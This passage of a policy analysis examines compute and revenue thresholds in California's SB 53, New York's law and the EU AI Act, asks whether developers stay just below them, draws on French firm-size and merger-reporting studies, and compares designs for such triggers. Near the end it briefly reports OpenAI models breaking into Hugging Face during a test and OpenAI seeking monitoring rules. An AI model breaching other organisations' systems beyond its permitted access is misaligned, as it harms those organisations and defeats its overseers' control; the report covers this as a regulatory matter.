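California and New York both considered larger fines. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. At Clark's 2024 prices, those maximums would be about $7 million and $21 million for a run of 10^26 operations. Unlike a fixed fine, a fine that rises with compute gives a developer a direct reason to train a smaller model. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, ten times the current ones.

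The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so companies with a lower turnover risk fines of more than 3%. The table shows each law's maximum penalty as a share of annual revenue, with revenue in dollars for the American laws and euros for the EU.

| Maximum fine | Revenue of 20 million | Revenue of 600 million | Revenue of 20 billion |
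|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | No fine | 0.17% | 0.005% |
| New York, one repeat violation | No fine | 0.5% | 0.015% |
| EU | 75% | 3% | 3% |

China can suspend a service, and the financial cost to the company is not fixed. A company whose income all comes from one public chatbot could lose all of it while the chatbot was offline.

The cost of compliance is harder to estimate. Out of Control calls compliance programmes on SB 53's scale expensive but gives no figure. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act does not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which the legislature added later. Brookings reports that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, and that Anthropic said the requirements largely matched its existing practices. For such companies, the extra cost is mostly writing, filing and legal review. If that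 work took 15 people at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $6 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue for a company just above $500 million.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality, with companies filing them even when nothing has changed. That would be bad for safety, but it would also make the duties so easy to meet that developers would gain little by avoiding them.

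### What a developer gives up by staying below

A developer that trains a smaller model than it planned falls behind until algorithms improve enough to make up for the missing compute. The research behind the earlier examples found that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, while Reason Foundation puts the doubling time at 16 months.

| Planned compute, as a multiple of the threshold | Delay with doubling every 9 months | Delay with doubling every 16 months | Computing cost saved at the 10^26 threshold |
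|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 months | 4 months | $14 million |
| 2 | 9 months | 16 months | $69 million |
| 5 | 21 months | 37 months | $276 million |

The savings, calculated from Clark's prices, offset part of the loss. But the developer planned the larger run because it expected the extra compute to earn more than it cost. The last few operations are usually the least valuable, so a small cut in compute may lose the developer little overall. A developer that had planned to use five times the threshold, however, would fall two or three years behind by cutting enough to stay below it.

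Holding down revenue makes less financial sense. A company heading for $550 million in revenue would have to turn away more than $50 million in sales to avoid duties that might cost $6 million, and would have to do so every year.

A company with many users in a market loses a lot by leaving it. OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users for ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). A company with no European customers gives up nothing by staying out, but it may never have planned to enter. In China, a company that does not file cannot have a public product.

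A small company planning a training run slightly above the European threshold probably has the strongest motive to stay below it. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations costs about $8 million. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would add $3 million a year, which the company could avoid by cutting its compute by a sixth, unless the Commission designated the model anyway. A small company at the American threshold has much less to avoid, because the duties there are lighter, cost little and carry no fines.

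### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France there is a peak at 49 employees, a dip from 50 to about 58, and a lower level after that.

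Garicano and colleagues estimated from the shape of the curve that the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Hiring the 50th worker cost a firm only about a fifth of one average annual wage, so even a modest cost seems to have held firms back. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. Firms just below the threshold were also unusually productive, as one would expect if it had kept some of them from growing.

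Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, dispute how much of the peak in firms with 49 employees is real. The peak appears in tax records, which contain the headcount that each employer declares. It disappeared when they recalculated headcount from payroll records, which are much harder to manipulate. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms that really had 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

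The false figures probably worked because hardly anyone checked them. Firms faced no tax penalty for putting an incorrect headcount on a tax return, but the declared headcount was often the only public figure for a firm's size, so unions and employees relied on it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much of the peak in declared headcounts, since France had 2,190 inspectors and workers are hard to hide. They also found that annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold, which suggests that some firms put off hiring. The peak is beyond doubt, but the real effect on growth is probably smaller than the peak implies.

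### Mergers too small to report

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a certain size. In 2001 Congress raised the minimum from roughly $10 million to $50 million. Mergers between those two amounts stayed subject to antitrust law, but the companies no longer had to report them.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared these newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, and compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group. He attributes essentially all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) reports that the sample contained more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years.

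Stapp accepts that the change increased mergers but not that it did harm. Some companies may have gone ahead because a merger without a filing is cheaper. The industry categories in the data are also much broader than real markets, so two companies in the same category may not compete. Later research on American dialysis clinics addresses part of this criticism. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt mergers reduced the quality of care, and that making clinics report every merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. These findings cover only one industry, in which a small merger can easily create a local monopoly.

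Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that companies also became more secretive. Mergers with an unpublished price rose by nearly 50% after 2001 relative to those with a published one. Wollmann inferred many of the missing prices from buyers' annual accounts, and most fell between $10 million and $100 million. A company that doesn't have to report a deal has a reason to keep quiet about it, because publicity could bring an investigation.

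### Platforms that count their own users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Each service publishes its own user count at least every six months, and the European Commission ends the extra duties once a service has stayed below that threshold for a full year. Fines can reach 6% of global sales, twice the AI Act's rate, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT, Roblox to fall under strictest EU rules for platforms* (2026).

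Some services have argued for a lower user count. RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando's VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act* explains that the fashion retailer Zalando wanted to include only users who saw products from outside sellers, which gave 31 million instead of 83 million. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025. Telegram declared 41 million users in February 2024, and the Belgian regulator told Euronews that other ways of counting could give different numbers (*Telegram still doesn't meet large platform requirements under DSA*, 2024).

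Porn sites reported the most suspicious figures. By February 2025 the four largest had all declared fewer users than six months earlier, and only XNXX was still above the threshold of 45 million. XNXX doubted the whole industry's figures, according to Brussels Signal's *WhatsApp faces tougher DSA rules while most porn sites do not* (2025), and heise online's *Digital Services Act* notes that observers thought they were far too low. However, the Commission assessed Stripchat's figures and agreed that the site had been below the threshold for a year.

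Other companies declared figures slightly above the threshold. Meta reported 46.8 million users for WhatsApp's public channels, according to The Star's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million* (2025), and the games company Roblox reported 46.6 million. Not every company that has control over its count lowers it.

ChatGPT stayed outside the heavier rules for a different reason, which was uncertainty about its legal category. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that it passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, but lawyers disagreed over whether a chatbot could be a search engine. The Commission designated it only in August 2026, although its user count had been far above the threshold for months.

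### What carries over to AI

Companies are most likely to cluster below a threshold when they can adjust the quantity in small steps and outsiders cannot easily verify it.

| Quantity | Small adjustments | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| French headcount | Easy, one hire at a time | Possible with payroll records, but rare |
| Price of a merger | Fairly easy, since the parties negotiate it | Hard if nobody announces the price |
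| Monthly users in the EU | Hard, but the counting method is open to dispute | Partly possible with web traffic data |
| Training compute | Easy, since a developer can stop a run early | Hard, since the developer holds the records |
| Annual revenue | Costly, since it means turning away sales | Fairly easy if an auditor has checked the accounts |
| Public service in China | Rarely possible, since most services are plainly public or private | Easy, since anyone can try to sign up |

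Training compute most resembles the French headcount, so the French result suggests that some developers would keep their training runs just below a threshold. The French firms that limited their headcount to 49 would otherwise have had up to about 58 employees, some 18% more. If AI developers behaved the same way, only those planning runs up to about 1.2 times the threshold would shrink them to stay below it. The analogy is loose because the range depends on how much it costs to comply with the duties.

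Competition should make avoidance rarer among leading AI developers than among French firms, and brief when it happens. A French furniture maker with 49 employees can stay that size for years without losing its customers. But frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a developer that matched the leaders at the threshold and then stayed there would have a fifth of their compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two.

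The merger study suggests that developers whose models are below the threshold anyway may test less or take more risks because no regulator is looking, an effect that would not appear as clustering. The user counts suggest that open disputes will mostly be about what to include in the count, such as synthetic data, because a company can defend a favourable counting method in public more easily than a false total.

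### Developers close to a line

DeepSeek does not appear to have deliberately kept V4-Pro below the European threshold. The model is the most obvious candidate for avoidance because its pre-training compute fell only about 3% short, but DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate that compute, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have left more room for later training. DeepSeek was also scaling up from V3. A near miss is not very surprising either. If models' compute totals were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about one in 75 of those in a tenfold range containing the threshold would fall within 3% below it.

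GPT-5 may have been below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is a weaker candidate for deliberate avoidance. OpenAI released it in August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53. OpenAI would also gain little by keeping one model below the threshold, because any other model above it would still make the company a frontier developer.

Smaller models are commercially attractive because they answer faster and are cheaper to train and run. Pinsent Masons expects other developers to follow DeepSeek's example and look for ways to cut compute and costs. Chinese developers also have limited access to advanced chips. Large companies outside the AI industry can avoid SB 53 by licensing someone else's model, but Out of Control expects almost all of them to do that anyway because building one is expensive.

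Companies have also tried to influence the laws, which is cheaper than shrinking a model. According to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed the final version of SB 53, while OpenAI and Google did not oppose it but stressed the need for federal rules that would override state ones. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of 2026 did not depend on whether a model was above 10^25 FLOP.

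In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. This is the nearest thing to a public admission that a developer changed its behaviour to stay below a threshold, but a compute threshold was not the cause. Meta's main concern was whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' data.

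None of these cases shows a developer shrinking a model or holding down its revenue to avoid a frontier AI law. Brookings and *Out of Control* both raise the possibility, but neither names a company that has deliberately stayed below a threshold.

### What missing disclosure hides

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that developers do not avoid thresholds, because the leading ones rarely publish their training compute. Withholding these figures is not evidence of avoidance either, since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's in March 2023, before any of these thresholds was law, citing competition and safety.

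Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to reveal a cluster of models just below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues simulated how errors in headcounts would blur the peak in French firm sizes. The peak was still visible with a typical error of about 16%, but almost vanished with errors of around 65%. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores typically have even larger errors. The French study also covered about 200,000 firms, while only dozens of models are near either compute threshold.

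Regulators have only part of the information that would help show whether developers stay below a threshold. The Commission might notice a shortage of models just above 10^25 from providers' notifications, but it would not see a cluster just below it. California receives no such notifications. The laws are also so new that developers planned many of the current models before SB 53 or the Commission's power to fine took effect.

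Employees would know why a company had scaled down a planned training run, but they have little reason to come forward. Training a smaller model to stay outside SB 53 is legal, so there would be no violation to report. If the company had never started a run above 10^26 operations, it would not be a frontier developer, and the law's whistleblower protections would not cover its staff.

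## How regulators can move or override the triggers

A developer that stops a training run just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP may gain nothing, because the European Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model. The Commission can also exempt a model above the threshold or change the threshold for everyone. In the United States, such changes mostly require new legislation. California's officials advise their legislature once a year, and Congress is considering bills that would replace the state laws on frontier AI.

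### Contesting the European presumption

Passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics mean the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. Nothing in Article 52 suspends the provider's duties while the Commission decides, so a provider has to start its risk assessment even if it expects the Commission to accept its argument.

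Suppose a company finishes a model in 2027 that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and performs about as well as GPT-4. In 2023 that model would have been among the most advanced in the world, and its provider would have had little basis for rebutting the presumption triggered by its training compute. In 2027 the provider could point to dozens of stronger models. Rebuttal can therefore correct for an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time and at the provider's expense.

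The word "exceptionally" suggests that the legislature expected few successful rebuttals. But if many models that pass the threshold are less capable than the most advanced ones, exceptions could become routine, and each would need its own decision. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, want a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism. Since the Act already has such a mechanism, they presumably want a broader or quicker one.

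### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for designation. The panel must give reasons, but the Commission decides what to do.

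Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for designation.

| Criterion | When the provider knows it | Checks by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Before training | Easy for open-weight models, hard for others |
| Quality or size of the training data | Before training | Hard |
| Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Roughly before training | Hard |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Before training | Easy after release |
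| Test results, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | After training | Possible with access to the model |
| Reach among businesses, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | After release | Hard, since the provider holds the records |
| Number of registered end users | After release | Partly possible |

The Act does not weight these criteria. A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's annotated text of the Act, calls for an overall assessment. Reaching 10,000 business users therefore creates a presumption about a model's reach but does not by itself make it a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This matters for AI agents because a model's training compute is a poor guide to which tools it can operate.

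Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index with far less compute. Under the criteria, its test results might count in favour of designation and its low compute total against it.

The legal standard may be a bigger obstacle to designation than the criteria. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, which the Act measures against the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a model a few months behind the leaders would not qualify on its capabilities, however dangerous it was. The Commission could instead read "most advanced" as a group of leading models, which seems more workable. Even then, a model that was cheap to train and matched the frontier of two years earlier would probably not qualify unless it had enough users to qualify on impact.

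Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, a designated provider can ask the Commission to reassess its model after six months, and again six months after each refusal, but each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The article also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP or published its list of models with systemic risk.

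Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It could therefore test a strong model whose provider had reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which makes it riskier to rely on a low compute total even if the Commission never uses the power. But the power is discretionary, and each use takes time and evidence. A developer might reasonably expect the Commission to start with models that many Europeans use.

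### Whether to raise the European threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but it does not specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered.

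Most of the political pressure is to raise the threshold. France and Germany pushed for this in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules. The simplification amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 left the threshold unchanged.

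In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. That order is a little worrying, because a higher threshold would make the law depend more on designation, which needs clear criteria. Bertuzzi reported that by April experts and national governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

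Erben and colleagues, in a study that the Joint Research Centre published but did not endorse, recommend setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. They advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach it.

No fixed figure will meet that target for long. In June 2025 the European threshold already covered too many models and the American one too few. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. If that is right, a European threshold at that level would be too low by the time it took effect.

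The obvious new threshold is still 10^26, because it would match the American laws. Another option is the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning tested, which is a tenth of the largest training run. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, that would be about 5 × 10^25. The table shows how each option would affect the hypothetical European firm and two real models, based on Epoch AI's rough estimates.

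| EU threshold | European firm's model, 3 × 10^25 | GPT-5, about 6.6 × 10^25 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, as now | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed |
| 5 × 10^25, a tenth of the largest known run | No presumption | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed |
| 10^26, as in the American laws | No presumption | No presumption | Systemic risk presumed |

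Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would remove one difference between the European and American rules. Developers could plan around a single number, and none would gain by choosing one market over the other for a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But models between the two thresholds would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. A European firm with such a model would keep its ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Unless the Commission designated the model, no law in the EU or the three American states would require the firm to assess whether it could cause a catastrophe.

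Even a shared 10^26 threshold would not cover exactly the same models in the EU and California. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, while California might not, so a model could exceed the threshold in the EU but not in California. The revenue test and the rules on internal use would also still differ.

If the aim is to help smaller European companies, as France and Germany suggest, a higher threshold is poorly targeted. It would give the same relief to GPT-5's developer, which earns billions of dollars a year. Simpler documents or longer deadlines for small providers would help them without easing the rules for large ones.

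### Measuring a model's reach

A model can also pose a risk to society because many people depend on it. Annex XIII already lists reach among its criteria for systemic risk, and one of the six outside studies that the European Commission (2025) gathered to help apply the Act examines that criterion.

A reach test would cover a small model used by 50 million people, which no compute threshold would. It would miss a very capable model that only a few hundred engineers use, so it could supplement a compute test but not replace it. It also works only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

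Counting users is harder for a model than for a website. Suppose a developer sells access to one company, which builds the model into an app with 20 million European users. The developer has one registered business user and may have no registered end users. If another developer publishes its model's parameters, people can run the model without registering anywhere, and download counts include people who never use it. Platforms already dispute how to count their users under the Digital Services Act. For models, regulators would also have to decide whether to count everyone who uses a product built on them.

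### California's yearly review and New York's register

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, as a summary of the law on the legal site JD Supra explains. Under SB 53, "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover frontier developers that are well resourced.

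The department also has to weigh advance notice to developers, simplicity and outside verification, and no single measure meets all its criteria. Compute is simple and gives developers advance notice, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Last year's revenue does fairly well on all three but reveals little about a model. A capability test could come closest to the goal of covering models at the frontier, but a developer would not know the result before training.

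Under SB 53, the department should also align its definitions with any that federal law adopts, as far as the statute's purposes allow. If Congress set a threshold of 10^25 operations and left the state laws in force, the department would have a reason to recommend cutting California's threshold tenfold, though the legislature could ignore the recommendation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of covered companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The current triggers limit that evidence, because a company just below 10^26 operations sends the state nothing and a start-up below $500 million in revenue sends little. California therefore learns least about the developers who could show whether its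 thresholds are in the right place. The department could partly make up for this by using public test results and inviting smaller developers to report voluntarily.

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to seek changes to the law.

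The proposal would fill a gap, since the breach triggered no disclosure rule in California. It would change which incidents count but not the compute and revenue thresholds. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could break into the same systems, and its developer would still not have to report it unless another of its models made it a frontier developer.

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have to register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will run the scheme. The state can act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to say what it would do.

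Registration gives New York a list of the companies that accept that the heavier duties apply to them, which California lacks. Companies assess their own compute, revenue and affiliates, so one that reads the definitions narrowly will not appear on the list. Still, DIGIT could compare the list with outside estimates and ask a missing developer why it has not registered. Chip Dispatch reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's results might one day support a capability test. The figures of 10^26 and $500 million are in the statute, so changing either would presumably take an amendment.

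### Federal proposals

As of early December 2026, no federal law had displaced the state tests. The executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary scheme, and the broader proposals were still bills or drafts. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September.

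One of the main bills is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill grew out of a draft by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

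In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a federal law with a different trigger. The law would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic suggested adding a capability threshold later, because dangerous models may come to need less compute.

This test fixes two weaknesses of the Californian test. It would cover a research start-up that spends $1.5 billion a year but has no sales, and an efficient AI company with $3 billion in AI revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would not cover the retail chain that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, because grocery sales are not AI revenue. It would also exclude the European firm with $200 million in revenue, unless that firm spent more than $1 billion on research.

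In October, a 37-page draft bill became public. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found no mention of Anthropic in the text and could not confirm who wrote it. Other reporting has largely settled that question. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers and that its head of federal affairs responded to critics by promising to revise the wording on state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reports that the company would revise the bill.

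The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It has two tiers of developer, with a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days, and a federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation. Hashim reads both this draft and the FRONTIER Act as displacing SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

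David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10^25 figure. In October he warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

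Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. A run of that size cost about $7 million at Clark's 2024 prices, and the price will probably keep falling. The revenue test would keep a small company out of the upper tier, so how much it would have to do depends on the duties in the lower one. His objection is much weaker against Anthropic's June framework, which exempts every developer below both financial limits.

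The draft's rule for counting compute gives Sacks a better argument than the threshold does. Its wording on fine-tuning closely resembles SB 53's, so it may also leave unclear whether someone who lightly modifies another developer's model becomes a frontier developer. At a threshold of 10^26, this ambiguity affects few open-weight models, but at 10^25 it would affect more, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Requiring a minimum compute contribution from the modifier, as the European one-third rule does, would avoid the problem.

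Europeans are debating a higher compute threshold, while the American draft would adopt the current European one. If the EU moved to 10^26 and Congress to 10^25, the tenfold gap would remain, but the United States would have the stricter threshold.

### Four ways to design a trigger

The table compares a fixed compute threshold, one that officials update on a schedule, a test of what a model can do, and a combination of compute and designation.

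| Design | Predictability | Verifiability | Resistance to avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | High, since the developer knows the figure before training | Low, since the developer holds the records | Low, and lower as algorithms improve |
| Updated compute threshold | Fairly high if changes apply only to later training runs | Low, for the same reason | Moderate, since a developer can still stop below the current figure |
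| Capability test | Low, since the result comes after training | Moderate, if outsiders can repeat the tests | Fairly high, since using less compute helps only if the model is weaker |
| Compute threshold plus designation | High above the threshold, lower just below it | Moderate | Fairly high if the regulator uses the power |

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments by the legal research group LawAI on the work of California's experts, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. Regular review reduces that risk. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would adjust automatically, but it would depend on figures that competitors keep secret. If Grok-3 had been the largest training run, Epoch AI's correction to its estimate for that model would have lowered the threshold from 4.6 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25. A developer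 whose model fell between those figures would have gained duties because of a revised estimate for someone else's model. An official figure announced a year ahead would be easier to plan around.

A capability test comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. It would treat Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 alike if they could do the same things. But results depend on the tools a model has, how long it can reason and how hard the testers try, so the developer and the regulator may reach different conclusions. A law that relied on a capability test alone would also give regulators no notice before training. Adding a capability threshold to a compute threshold, as Anthropic suggests, would avoid that last problem.

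How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it chooses. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so staying below either one avoids them. The EU applies its heavier duties to models that pass the compute threshold or that the Commission designates, so one below the threshold can still be covered. Requiring every test to be met protects small companies better than requiring only one, but it also leaves more room for avoidance.

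A compute threshold with designation seems the best of the four designs for catching dangerous models without surprising most developers. Developers above the threshold get early notice, and the regulator can still act on an unusually strong model below it. The main drawback is uncertainty for companies just under the threshold. The Commission could reduce this by publishing what test results and other evidence it would consider enough to designate a model. California could copy the design by letting a state office designate individual models, subject to appeal in court, but the legislature would first have to grant that power.
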